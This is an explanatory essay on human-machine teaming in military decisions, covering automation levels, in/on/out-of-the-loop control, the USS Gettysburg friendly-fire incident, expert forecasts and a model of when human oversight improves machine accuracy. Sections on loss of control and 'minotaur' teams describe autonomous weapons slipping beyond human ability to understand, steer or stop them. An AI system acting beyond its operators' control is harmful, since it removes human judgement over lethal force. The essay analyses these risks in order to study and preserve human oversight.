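# Human-machine teaming in military decisions: what experts expect, from human-AI synthesis to loss of human control

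## What does human-machine teaming mean in a military decision?

In human-machine teaming, people and partly autonomous machines share the tasks of sensing, deciding and acting towards one military purpose. The machine may be a robot, such as an uncrewed aircraft that flies ahead of a piloted one to scout or draw fire, or it may be software, such as a program that marks vehicles in drone footage so that an analyst knows where to look. Some experts expect people and machines to decide better together than either would alone, while others expect people to lose control of weapons they still formally command. Much of this disagreement depends on which parts of a decision the machine takes over and which are left to the person.

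### Why armed forces want it, and how they define it

Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle argue in a UK government note of May 2024 that modern sensors produce data too fast and in too great a quantity for people to process, so commanders need machines to analyse it while people deal with uncertainty and draw on experience. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) gives another reason for using machines, which is that an enemy can jam the radio link to a remotely piloted drone, and a drone that does more by itself needs the link less. In *What, Why and When?*, a 2024 study for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto add faster operations, relief for operators who would otherwise have too many robots to steer, and fewer soldiers killed. They also explain why armed forces keep people involved. Many people object to machines that kill on their own,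 and the study judged in early 2024 that AI systems still failed in surprising ways and could be deceived by an enemy.

Official definitions of human-machine teaming are loose. The UK Ministry of Defence describes human-machine teams as "the effective integration of humans and machines into our war fighting systems". Rickli and colleagues complain that this avoids defining the term. They point out that a soldier whose drone software recognises a target and passes it to the artillery already fits the description, though nobody would call the drone a teammate. They would reserve the word "team" for partners that share an understanding of the situation, communicate in both directions and swap tasks when needed. On their scale from tool to teammate, Project Maven, a Pentagon programme whose software flags objects in surveillance footage, is near the tool end. The uncrewed "loyal wingman" aircraft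 now in development are closer to being teammates but still fall short.

American definitions are no stricter. In *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government, adopts a definition that requires only one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. The committee adds that calling the two a team does not make them equal in authority or responsibility. It also reports that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "teammate" because he thinks it will mislead users about what the machine can do. He prefers "supertools". By contrast, Nurkin and Siegel (2023), in *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, urged the Pentagon to widen its definitions beyond robots to include software that only gives advice.

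The broad sense is more useful for thinking about control, because a machine affects who controls a weapon as soon as it shapes a person's decision, whether or not it counts as a teammate.

### One decision on a warship

Suppose a warship is on patrol at night and an unidentified aircraft turns towards it. The crew members who must respond sit in the combat information center, the room from which the crew directs the ship in combat.

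Detection comes first, and machines do nearly all of it. The radar sends out pulses and receives echoes. Software joins successive echoes into a "track", a symbol on a screen with the position, height and speed of an aircraft that no one has seen directly.

The crew then has to work out what the track is. An electronic system called identification friend or foe sends the aircraft a coded query, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically. A data link lets ships and aircraft on the same side share their positions. Software can combine these signals and label the track friendly, hostile or unknown, or an operator can do it by hand. *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense* describes the watch team's whole job as search, detection and classification, with strict rules of engagement (standing orders on when the crew may fire) limiting what the team does next. According to the paper,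 fast missiles also make the team prone to confusing one track with another.

The next question is whether the aircraft is a threat. *TEWA decision support*, a review of software for evaluating threats and assigning weapons to them, separates capability from intent. Capability is fairly straightforward to assess from things like the formation's size, its weapons and its distance from whatever the crew is defending, but judging intent is often subjective. A computer can measure how fast an aircraft is approaching, but a pilot approaching fast may be attacking, lost or returning home.

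After that, a person or a machine chooses whether to fire, warn, turn away or wait. Software can rank the threats, match each to a missile and propose an engagement. Finally, an officer fires the missile with a key or the system launches it automatically, and the missile then largely guides itself.

A machine can take any of these steps, and on some ships in some modes it can take all of them. So describing a ship's air defence as "automated" is not very informative unless we specify which steps are automated and to what degree.

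### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave engineers a way to ask that question. They divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different level, on a ten-level scale from low to high, so a system has a profile rather than a single degree of automation. On the warship, acquisition might be almost wholly automated, analysis mostly automated, the decision half automated, and the launch manual.

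Parasuraman and colleagues also held that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, a radar operator who once interpreted raw echoes now checks the labels that software attaches to tracks. Checking requires different knowledge, because the operator has to know where a label came from and whether the equipment that produced it is currently working.

The four stages show how a decision can be highly automated even when a human fires the weapon. Suppose software on a ship detects the track, labels it hostile, ranks it first among nine threats and picks the missile, and an officer then turns a key. The officer performs only the last stage. The officer may refuse, but all the evidence on the screen comes from the same software that recommends the shot, so the officer would need grounds from another source.

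On a second hypothetical ship, the crew identifies the aircraft by radio and by comparing sources, argues about its intent, decides to fire, and leaves the launch sequence to a computer. The last stage is more automated than on the first ship. Most people would still say that the second crew made the decision while the first crew approved one, and I think they would be right.

### In, on and out of the loop

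The usual terms distinguish only three cases. *In the loop* means a human must approve each action, *on the loop* means a human can watch and veto, and *out of the loop* means no human has any part once the system is running. MITRE, an American research organisation, distinguishes five modes in a report on aviation automation, and the loop terms correspond to them roughly as follows.

| Mode | What the system does | What the human does | Loop term |
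|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | Nothing | Decides and acts | In |
| Decision support | Suggests | Decides and acts | In |
| Consensual | Decides and acts, if the human concurs | Concurs | In |
| Monitored | Decides and acts | Can only veto | On |
| Full automation | Decides and acts | Nothing | Out |

"In the loop" describes three quite different roles here. An officer may weigh a machine's suggestion, concur with a machine's decision, or have no machine to help.

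*Supervisory control* is an older and wider idea, in which a human sets the goals and limits of an automated system, monitors it, and steps in when something goes wrong. The National Academies trace the term to a 1934 study of how factory workers divided up their tasks, decades before engineers applied it to machines. The term covers a captain who tells the ship's defences which sector to cover and then watches them, as well as someone who sets the limits in the morning and checks the results at night.

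A *decision-support system* is software that sorts information or recommends actions while a human formally decides. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, note that armed forces and others have used such systems since the 1970s, at first with hand-built decision trees and more recently with models that learn from data. The systems combine scattered reports into a picture of the situation and can then generate and rank courses of action. Wood and colleagues treat them separately from weapons because an objection to one kind of system may not apply to another.

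An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense's rule on such weapons is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared it with the 2012 version and found the definition almost unchanged. The department dropped the word "human" before "operator" but defined an operator as a person. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) shows that the definition also includes weapons that an operator supervises, so a weapon with a human on the loop is autonomous in the Pentagon's sense.

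Warships are a standard example of how the human role can change with the situation. In its 2012 directive, the US Department of Defense allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to select and engage targets, other than people, to defend crewed vessels against very fast or very numerous attacks. A crew that is normally in the loop can therefore move to being on the loop during a missile barrage.

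The labels also have little official standing. Before the 2023 revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in Pentagon policy. The department instead asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a legal standard that has its own difficulties. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues more broadly that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse supervised, semi-autonomous and lethal autonomous systems.

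### A captain in the loop

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The carrier's group had just carried out its first strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen and then spent hours fighting off drones and cruise missiles, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The data link kept dropping out. A new watch took over in the combat information center while American jets were returning to the carrier. The Washington Times (2025), citing the Navy's investigation, reported that the new operators did not know the ship's friend-or-foe system had malfunctioned. The returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts.

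Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. the Gettysburg fired two missiles at two of those jets. One hit, and the jet's crew ejected; the other missed. The ship's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it. The investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" (Air Force Times, *Five minutes of chaos*, 2025) and judged his decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" on the information he had (Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*, 2025).

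A human was in the loop throughout, since the captain had the authority to fire and used it, and no machine overrode him. But there was no threat, because the contacts were his own side's jets coming home. The term "in the loop" correctly describes his role that night but doesn't convey how little he understood.

The investigators blamed rushed training and poor communication along with the failed equipment, and they found "multiple data points" that should have led the crew to recognize the jets as friendly, so the equipment alone doesn't explain the error. The case shows, more narrowly, that a person can hold the full formal power to decide while working from a false picture, and that part of that picture can come from a broken machine that nobody in the room knows is broken.

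### Three conditions for real control

If the labels cannot distinguish a captain who understands from one who does not, we need other criteria, and the work of a NATO working group offers a start. According to the National Academies, Boardman and Butcher of that group concluded in 2019 that a person has meaningful control over an AI system only if they have freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to do so, sufficient understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. These five conditions reduce without much loss to three: enough information, enough time, and a working means to intervene.

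*Information* covers both the situation outside and the machine itself. An officer needs to know what the track is doing and whether the equipment that labelled it is reliable at that moment. This information has to reach the person who decides. There were signs aboard the Gettysburg that the jets were friendly, but the captain could use a sign on one operator's screen only if someone reported it.

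*Time* means time to use the information before the action becomes irreversible. In an invented but plausible example, a missile flying at 300 metres a second appears on radar 30 kilometres away and will arrive in 100 seconds. If detection and classification take 40 seconds and the defending missile needs 30 to reach its target, the crew has 30 seconds to question the classification, find another source and decide. Faster classification would give the crew more time, which is one argument for automating the analysis, but it helps only if commanders leave the extra seconds to the crew instead of using them to fire sooner.

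A *working means to intervene* requires that the person be free to refuse and that the refusal reach the weapon in time to affect what it does, so a stop button alone is not enough. On the night of the Gettysburg shooting, someone said "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and Defense-Aerospace describes word of possible friendly fire spreading through the chain of command while missiles could still be fired.

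A person needs all three at once, because even perfect information doesn't help without time to consider it, and someone with no reason to suspect an error has no reason to use a veto. Whether a person is "in" or "on" the loop doesn't determine whether these conditions are met. A supervisor on the loop who has a clear display, several minutes and a reliable way to abort may control a weapon better than an officer in the loop who approves each shot in five seconds. How much is "enough" is a matter of judgement and will differ between a ship under missile attack and a headquarters planning tomorrow's strikes.

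## What do experts expect, and where do they disagree?

Experts on human-machine teaming mostly accept that machines will take over more steps in military decisions. They disagree about what people will then do, and so about whether people will keep the information, time and means to intervene that real control requires. Five expectations recur: a synthesis of human and machine judgement, a partnership that a human leads, a few people supervising many machines, machines directing people, and a loss of human control. More than one can come true, since an army could have human-led teams at headquarters and machine-led teams in its artillery. Each expectation is therefore best read as a claim about what will be typical.

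### Synthesis

The most hopeful expectation is that human and machine judgement will combine so closely that the pair decides better than either alone. Macak and Jensen (2017) found this hope in the US Department of Defense's "third offset strategy", a plan to stay ahead of rivals by building networks that join the strengths of people and machines. In *Beyond DOTMLPF-P* (Frazier, Jordan and colleagues, 2024), five officers studying at the US Army War College expect commanders to combine their own ethical judgement with machine computing and decide at nearly machine speed. They also think devices that read brain signals without surgery will probably carry messages between soldiers and machines. For the claim about speed, they cite a Deloitte study on using AI to reduce bias in decisions, not a trial with commanders.

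The expectation of human-AI synthesis is wrong if the machine alone, or the person alone, regularly decides as well as the two together on the same task. A good result from the pair is not enough to establish synthesis, because it might be due entirely to the machine.

### Partnership with a human in charge

Paul Scharre, an American writer on autonomous weapons, coined the term "centaur warfighting" for teams in which people control, supervise or command machines. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, summarise his case before arguing against it. Machines react quickly, absorb a great deal of data and strike precisely, but they cope badly with unexpected circumstances and the moral dilemmas of war, which people handle better. Scharre therefore expects that in most uses a team will outperform either people or machines fighting separately, though he allows some role for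 fully autonomous weapons.

Scharre's model is C-RAM, an American defence system in which radar and computers aim a fast-firing gun at incoming rockets, shells and mortar rounds. The system can engage targets without a person, but US doctrine requires an operator to authorise each engagement, which lowers the risk of hitting friendly forces. Scharre also counts some arrangements with a human on the loop as centaurs, and suggests they may become necessary as fighting speeds up.

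A human who really leads must sometimes refuse the machine's proposals. Scharre's view would be weakened if operators approved nearly everything the machine proposed, including its mistakes. A low refusal rate alone proves little, because operators have few reasons to refuse a very accurate machine, so the better test is how they respond when the machine is wrong.

### A few people supervising many machines

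In *Human-Machine Teaming 2030-2040*, a student report from the previous War College class, Adams, Shuford and colleagues (2023) expect people to step further back. They judged that most military systems at the time kept a human in the loop. They expect many important ones, including those for command and intelligence, to have moved a long way towards a human on the loop by 2040. Soldiers would learn to assign tasks to large teams of robots. The students expect on-the-loop control to predominate in defence against missiles and cyberattacks, where they think the response must be fast and needs little human judgement. Frazier and colleagues describe a similar idea from Jaclyn Hoke of Collins Aerospace, in which a person would choose a "play", as a quarterback does in American football, and the machines would carry it out.

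Attention limits how many machines one person can supervise. Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones, and each needs a 30-second decision every ten minutes. Those decisions fill all ten minutes, even if they never overlap. When two drones need a decision at once, one must wait or act unsupervised. Designers can make the drones request decisions less often, but then the operator knows less about each drone when a request arrives. The expectation that one person will supervise many machines would be in doubt if supervisors of large groups regularly noticed failures too late to stop them, or if armed forces found that they needed nearly as many supervisors as machines.

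### Machines directing people

The philosophers Sparrow and Henschke think Scharre has the roles backwards for much of warfare. They use the name "minotaur" for teams in which a machine directs and people do the physical work, after the creature of Greek myth with a bull's head on a man's body.

Their argument starts from uneven progress in technology. Early AI researchers expected tasks like chess and mathematics to be the hard part, but perception, movement and handling objects turned out to be harder. In 2023 Sparrow and Henschke judged that AI was still advancing much faster than robotics. If so, it will often be easier to replace the person who decides what to do than the person who does it.

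This has already happened in some civilian work. Amazon's warehouse software assigns goods to whatever spot will save collection time, with no fixed place for each product, so workers need a handheld device to find anything. Many long-haul truck drivers follow routes that logistics software assigns, while sensors report their speed and driving.

Sparrow and Henschke think military writers have overlooked this because the best-known military robots fly. An aircraft has relatively few navigation problems and doesn't need to pick anything up. On land, soldiers have to cross mud and snow, haul and load shells, build defences and clear buildings, and at sea, sailors have to load weapons and service engines. Meanwhile, software can combine feeds from drones, satellites and helmet cameras to find targets in close to real time, and Sparrow and Henschke think existing or near-future AI could also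 plan a ship's route, control its air defences and rank its targets. An artillery battery might therefore consist of people who haul and load the guns and a computer that picks the targets, and perhaps also aims and fires. Sparrow and Henschke cite a press report that Ukraine's forces had taken significant steps towards this arrangement.

Scharre would reply that machines lack the judgement to choose targets lawfully. Sparrow and Henschke answer that this judgement can be easy in some settings. If every enemy tank in an area is a lawful target, software only has to tell tanks from civilian vehicles. That seems right for some battles between regular armies, but it doesn't help with a tank whose crew is trying to surrender, or with a city where fighters and civilians drive the same cars.

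In 2022 the US Army asked industry about adding target detection, mission planning and a "digital battlefield assistant" to a headset it has been developing to show soldiers tactical information. Sparrow and Henschke doubt that software meant only to give advice will remain an assistant. People tend to trust a machine that has usually been right. Its advice may also be better than the soldier's own judgment, because it draws on many sensors, so a soldier who overrules it could endanger the squad. Eventually its advice would have the force of an order, even if nobody had decided to put it in command. They suspect that this is already true of C-RAM and of Phalanx, a similar gun that defends ships. If so, the ship's officer who only turns the key on the software's choice would also be part of a minotaur.

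Much of the argument depends on this step, which has weaker evidence than the claim that AI has outpaced robotics. Research on automation bias supports it, but people also reject good advice from machines. The comparison with warehouses is also imperfect because Amazon arranged its warehouses around its software, and nobody there is trying to deceive that software, whereas an enemy would.

Sparrow and Henschke expect machine-led teams to defeat human-led ones, so they think armies will have a strong incentive to adopt them. In the long term, they say, an AI might do the work of a general. That would require simulations accurate enough for software to learn from them how to fight real wars, and they say current simulations represent weapons, terrain and local populations too poorly.

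Sparrow and Henschke see moral arguments on both sides. Minotaurs might reduce friendly fire, expose soldiers to less danger and help a just cause to win. But Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means, and it is hard to see how a machine could show soldiers that respect. Sparrow and Henschke concede that human generals also send soldiers to their deaths for larger purposes, so it is hard to limit the objection to machines. They still sense that something is wrong with giving a machine that authority. They add that anyone who thinks machines must not give people orders will find it hard to explain why machines may kill people.

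The two philosophers admit that the contrast between centaurs and minotaurs is overdrawn. An AI might lead a squad, making it a minotaur, while a human officer commands the AI, making the team a centaur at a higher level. The concession is sensible, but it makes the prediction hard to test unless we choose the level in advance. At the level of a squad or gun crew, the prediction would be less plausible if soldiers often overruled the software and were right to, or if robots could load guns and clear buildings before commanders trusted software to choose targets.

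### People as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares the human in the team to a soldier who handles a combat assault dog. Wood objects to the centaur model because a centaur is a single creature, whereas a machine that runs by itself may do something its human partner neither ordered nor wanted. The partner is then closer to managing the machine than to controlling it from moment to moment. Dog handlers are used to this. They cannot see how the dog reaches its decisions, but they have worked with it long enough to sense when it is likely to misbehave.

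Wood argues that handlers should start working with a system while engineers are still training it, so they can see its mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field, the handler judges whether releasing the system is safe and lawful, and must halt a strike that would put too many civilians at risk. Afterwards, the handler helps technicians work out what went wrong and has some say in any retraining. The handler is also responsible for what the machine does, as a dog handler is for the dog. Wood hopes this will answer the worry that nobody is to blame when an autonomous system kills the wrong people.

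Wood acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Networked software can repeat one mistake across many machines at once, which a dog cannot do. The handler also has to learn different warning signs, because dogs fail from fear or frenzy, while software fails from causes such as programming errors, bad training data or enemy interference. Soldiers can also become too attached to a machine. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. One remedy would be to pair the soldier with the software and load it into a vehicle only before a mission, so that losing the vehicle would not mean losing the partner.

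Wood's proposal is a sketch and has not been tested. Its weakest point may be the assumption that a handler's familiarity with a machine lasts. A software update can change the machine's behaviour overnight, and the handler's feel for the old version could then mislead them. The method also suits a person working with one system better than a person working with hundreds. A fair test would compare how well handlers who trained alongside a system and operators who received it finished could predict its failures. If the handlers did no better, there would be little reason to prefer Wood's approach.

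Wood recommends an arrangement, while Sparrow and Henschke predict one. Both views could be right if armed forces would benefit from training handlers but mostly fail to do so.

### Loss of control

In 2001, Thomas Adams (not the Adams on the War College team) gave an early version of the most pessimistic expectation. According to Sparrow and Henschke, he argued that AI would speed up battle until people had too little time to decide, and that armed forces might have little choice but to give many decisions to machines.

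People can delegate a decision and still keep control of it. A gun crew may take its targets from software while an officer above them can still switch the software off. Control is lost when nobody at any level can understand, steer or stop the system in time, and this could happen without anyone choosing it. So Adams's argument leads to loss of control only if the people who delegate cannot take the decisions back. Evidence that commanders in fast, real fighting regularly caught machine errors in time to prevent harm would count against the argument.

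### What 30 experts thought in 2021

*Negative Multiplicity* (Favaro, Renic and Kühn, 2022) reports a survey of 30 experts on twelve military technologies. Researchers at IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, ran the survey in the autumn of 2021. It had 54 questions for each technology, and they looked for experts who could assess at least five of them. The experts estimated how mature each technology would be in the United States, Russia and China by 2030 and 2040. They also scored its likely effects from zero to five, usually with separate scores for benefit and harm.

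Favaro and colleagues grouped the effects under three headings. Arms race stability means states have no incentive to enlarge or improve their nuclear forces. Crisis stability means they have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Humanitarian principles are the moral and legal limits on force, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Three of the twelve technologies are most directly relevant to human-machine teaming.

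| Technology | Arms race stability | Crisis stability | Humanitarian principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for command, communications and intelligence | Strengthens | Strengthens | Weakens |
| AI for weapons | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Cognitive enhancement of people | Weakens | Strengthens | Weakens |

"Strengthens" means only that the average benefit score was higher than the average harm score. The two scores were close for AI in command and intelligence, which Favaro and colleagues call the most neutral of the twelve technologies. All 30 experts were based in Western Europe or North America. Favaro and colleagues think this is probably why many of the effects the experts called stabilising were gains for the United States and its allies.

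In their comments, the experts thought that AI in command could make accidental escalation less likely by giving leaders a clearer picture in a crisis. But they warned that operators might accept its conclusions uncritically, and that shorter decision times could push leaders to use their weapons for fear of losing them. They thought better information might help commanders spare civilians, but flawed algorithms would endanger civilians and give negligent commanders something to blame. Their comments on arms racing were more pessimistic than the score, as they expected Russia and China to compete harder to close the gap with the United States.

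They were more worried about AI in weapons. They mentioned poor targeting data, a loss of meaningful human control over key decisions, and the danger that governments would go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers were at risk. Some thought such weapons could help American allies deter larger forces, or could protect civilians by being more precise. Several doubted that the weapons would perform as well as their advocates claimed.

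Cognitive enhancement covers drugs, genetic changes and brain-computer links, which are the most literal form of human-AI synthesis. The experts thought it could keep leaders alert and help them process information under pressure. But enhanced people would still make mistakes, possibly ones that others would find harder to notice. The experts saw no agreement on which qualities to enhance, for example whether a leader in a crisis needs better reasoning or more composure. They also noted that hackers could attack networked implants, and asked whether altering people's minds might itself undermine meaningful human control. If synthesis is valuable because a person adds independent judgement, a link that lets others tamper with that judgement could remove that value.

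The experts gave these opinions before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and before chatbots came into wide use. Their forecast dates deserve particular caution. The experts expected all twelve technologies to be ready for use by 2040, but Favaro and colleagues suspect that naming 2040 as the end point encouraged that answer. They also cite research that found experts' past forecasts of AI progress were poor.

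### The Army War College forecasts

General James Rainey, the head of US Army Futures Command, set the questions for both War College teams. The 2024 team studied how integrating people and machines would change warfare between 2030 and 2040. Both teams used "unlikely" to mean a probability of 31–45%, "likely" to mean 56–70%, and "highly likely" to mean 71–85%.

| Forecast | Stated likelihood | Team |
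|---|---|---|
| Human-machine integration fundamentally reshapes the character of war between 2030 and 2040 | Highly likely | Frazier and colleagues |
| Computers analyse unstructured information in real time to support command decisions by 2040 | Highly likely | Frazier and colleagues |
| Military jobs shift from physical towards cognitive work by 2040 | Likely | Frazier and colleagues |
| AI becomes fully capable of ethical decisions, empathy and adaptive learning by 2040 | Unlikely | Frazier and colleagues |
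| Many important systems move significantly towards on-the-loop control by 2040 | Highly likely | Adams and colleagues |
| An enforceable international standard governs AI by 2035 | Unlikely | Adams and colleagues |

The percentages look more precise than the research behind them justifies. Each team had five students, worked for less than one academic year, and reported moderate confidence in its findings. Adams and colleagues say they were not experts in the subject. Frazier and colleagues used AI tools such as ChatGPT in their research, though they say they validated the answers. Some of the evidence also has little to do with war. Adams and colleagues support a forecast about military intelligence software that people can talk to with a finding that more than half of millennials rely on digital assistants. It is also unclear what evidence in 2040 would show whether the character of war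 had been "fundamentally" reshaped.

Frazier and colleagues expect soldiers to do less physical work and more thinking. This forecast is easier to check, and it directly contradicts Sparrow and Henschke, who expect machines to take over the thinking and leave the physical work to people.

### Three sources of disagreement

Some of these disputes are about how capable machines will become. Scharre's case for human leadership depends on machines continuing to struggle with surprises and moral judgement. Sparrow and Henschke argue for keeping people to do the team's physical work, which depends on robots continuing to struggle with mud, stairs and heavy shells. Rapid progress in robotics would weaken that argument, but it would not put people back in command and might remove them from the team altogether. Sparrow and Henschke also note that the software that would let robots cope with rough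 terrain might make AI better at strategy and command.

Experts also disagree about how people behave when they work with machines. Scharre calls the C-RAM gun a centaur, while Sparrow and Henschke suspect that it is a minotaur. They agree that an operator must authorise each engagement, but differ over whether the operator exercises judgement or simply goes along with the machine. Better technology won't settle this, but records of what operators do when the machine is wrong could. Wood is more optimistic and believes that the right training can give people well-founded suspicions. Adams and colleagues list too little and too much trust as separate dangers, which suggests that training people simply to trust machines more, or less, would be a mistake.

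Finally, experts disagree about whether rivals will show restraint. Even if every commander preferred to have a human approve each shot, each might drop the requirement for fear that an enemy without it would shoot first. Adams and colleagues cite a 2020 RAND report that makes this point about defences against fast attacks, and Thomas Adams makes a similar argument about the speed of battle. The pressure is real where seconds decide whether a missile hits a ship, but weaker where an extra minute makes little difference. Speed also has drawbacks, and a faster decision aboard the Gettysburg would not have saved the jet that its crew shot down.

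Adams and colleagues expect American ethics and law to limit the country's use of autonomous weapons even if its adversaries are less careful. Favaro and colleagues see signs of an arms race in the new technologies and expect the great powers to resist controls. They also point out that the United States, Russia and China may reach similar levels of technology by 2040, and that arms control can become more attractive to a leading country as a rival catches up, because it has less advantage to give up.

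## Do people and machines decide better together than apart?

On average, people working with a machine decide better than people working alone, but worse than the person or the machine alone, whichever is better. The case for synthesis depends on teams beating the better partner, although there may be legal or moral reasons to keep an officer involved even when the software would decide better alone. Results vary widely, and some teams do beat both partners.

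### From symbiosis to centaurs

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), by the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, is the classic statement of the hope for human-machine synthesis. Licklider wanted people and computers to work so closely that the partnership would think as no human brain had before. When he recorded his own working hours, he found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time preparing to think, by doing things like finding figures, converting them to the same units and plotting graphs. A computer could do those chores while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the results. One of his examples was a military commander, who could not wait days for a programmer to prepare each calculation because the battle would be over by then.

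Licklider thought the partnership between people and machines might be temporary, because machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does. He guessed that the partnership might last 10 years or 500.

Chess went through such a period over about two decades. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had machines. The amateurs were good at knowing which program to trust in which kind of position. Kasparov concluded in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that a weak player with a machine could beat a strong player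 with a machine if the weak player had a better way of working with it.

That skill lost most of its value as chess programs improved. In 2005 the programs still had weaknesses that people could learn to recognise, such as poor long-term planning in blocked positions. As programmers removed these weaknesses, people had fewer errors to correct and were more likely to spoil a good move when they overruled the program. In correspondence chess, where the rules let players use programs for days on a single move, most games between top players now end in draws. Players still choose which lines the programs examine, but this rarely wins a game.

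Military writers took up the idea while a human partner still helped a chess program win. Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense who promoted the third offset strategy, cited the 2005 amateurs as a model for human-machine teams, and Scharre's term "centaur" is what chess players called such teams. People should stay useful for longer in war than in chess, because chess has fixed rules, both players can see every piece, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. But the centaurs' advantage in chess came from machine faults that a person could recognise, and engineers work to remove such faults.

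Chinese researchers call a similar idea hybrid intelligence, and the Chinese government's 2017 plan for developing AI made it a research priority. *Hybrid-augmented intelligence* (2017), by Nanning Zheng and colleagues, describes two forms. In the first, a person steps in when the computer has low confidence in its answer, and the system then learns from the correction. In the second, engineers build software that imitates the way the brain works, which needn't involve a team. Elsa Kania studied Chinese military writing on AI for *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) and found both interest in hybrid intelligence and an expectation that battle might become too fast for people to follow. Zheng's first form divides the work sensibly, but it fails if the computer is confident in a wrong answer.

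### Would a direct link to the brain help?

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its N3 programme in 2018 to develop brain-computer interfaces that healthy soldiers could use without surgery. It wanted a device that could read from and write to 16 separate points in a small volume of brain tissue, with a delay of at most 50 milliseconds. Its suggested uses included controlling groups of drones and defending computer networks.

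The best-documented interfaces are a long way from that goal, because they depend on surgical implants in people who are paralysed. Willett and colleagues (2023) decoded one woman's attempts to speak at 62 words a minute, but got about a quarter of the words wrong when she could use a large vocabulary. Card and colleagues (2024) got about 97% of words right for a man with motor neurone disease, at a slower pace. Results without surgery are poorer. In 2025, researchers at Meta used a magnetic brain scanner to decode what people were typing and got about a third of the characters wrong on average. These results matter for people who cannot speak, but a healthy officer can already give an order faster by voice, since ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute.

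An older DARPA project came closer to combining two kinds of judgement. Software picked out possible threats from a wide-angle camera, and a person wearing a cap of electrodes looked at the images while a computer monitored their brain signals for a response to something significant. DARPA reported in 2012 that adding the person cut false alarms from 810 an hour to five, and that the system recognised 91% of targets. The person clearly helped, but only by recognising what was in the pictures. The figures don't show whether the cap worked better than giving the same person a button to press.

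A faster link saves time only between deciding and acting. In the earlier missile example, an interface that saved half a second on a key press would give the crew 30.5 seconds instead of 30 to question the classification, with the same information on their screens. Aboard the Gettysburg, it would have let the crew carry out a mistaken order slightly sooner. An interface that could put new information into the brain might do more, but the officer would still have to work out whether it was true.

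### When a person improves a machine's decisions

Suppose a machine classifies 100 radar contacts and gets 90 right. Its human partner corrects four of its errors but changes five correct answers to wrong ones. The team gets 89 right, one fewer than the machine alone. If the person would have gotten 80 right without the machine, the team looks like a large improvement to anyone who compares it only with the person.

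The partner in this example was reasonably careful. They corrected 40% of the machine's errors and changed less than 6% of its correct answers to wrong ones. But the machine had given nine times as many correct answers as wrong ones.

The general condition follows from the same sum. Let *a* be the share of cases the machine gets right, *r* the share of its errors that the person repairs, and *s* the share of its correct answers that the person spoils. Then

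team accuracy = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

and the team beats the machine only if (1 − *a*)*r* is greater than *as*, which is the same as

*r*/*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

To beat a machine that is right 90% of the time, a team needs a person who is more than nine times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The partner above was about seven times as likely. The ratio needs to exceed only 1.5 if the machine is right 60% of the time, but 99 if it is right 99% of the time. The same person can therefore improve on a mediocre machine and make a good one worse, which is roughly what happened in chess. For synthesis, the team must also beat the person alone, which is the harder test when the person is better than the machine.

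*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports an experiment in which participants chose between two options after seeing an AI's recommendation. They followed 81.6% of the correct recommendations, overrode 35.1% of the incorrect ones, and chose correctly 66.1% of the time. Those rates imply that the AI was right in about two-thirds of cases, so the participants with AI help were almost exactly as accurate as the AI alone. To beat it, they needed to be more than twice as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, and they were about 1.9 times as likely.

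When weapons are involved, some errors are worse than others, and a count of correct answers ignores the difference. If the four repaired errors were friendly jets that the machine had labelled hostile, and the five spoiled answers were cheap drones that another ship shot down a minute later, the team with 89 correct answers is much better than the machine alone. If one of the five was a missile that the officer took for an airliner, the team may be much worse. Adding a person therefore helps only if they prevent more harm by repairing errors than they cause by spoiling correct answers. To apply this test, commanders have to say in advance how bad each kind of error would be.

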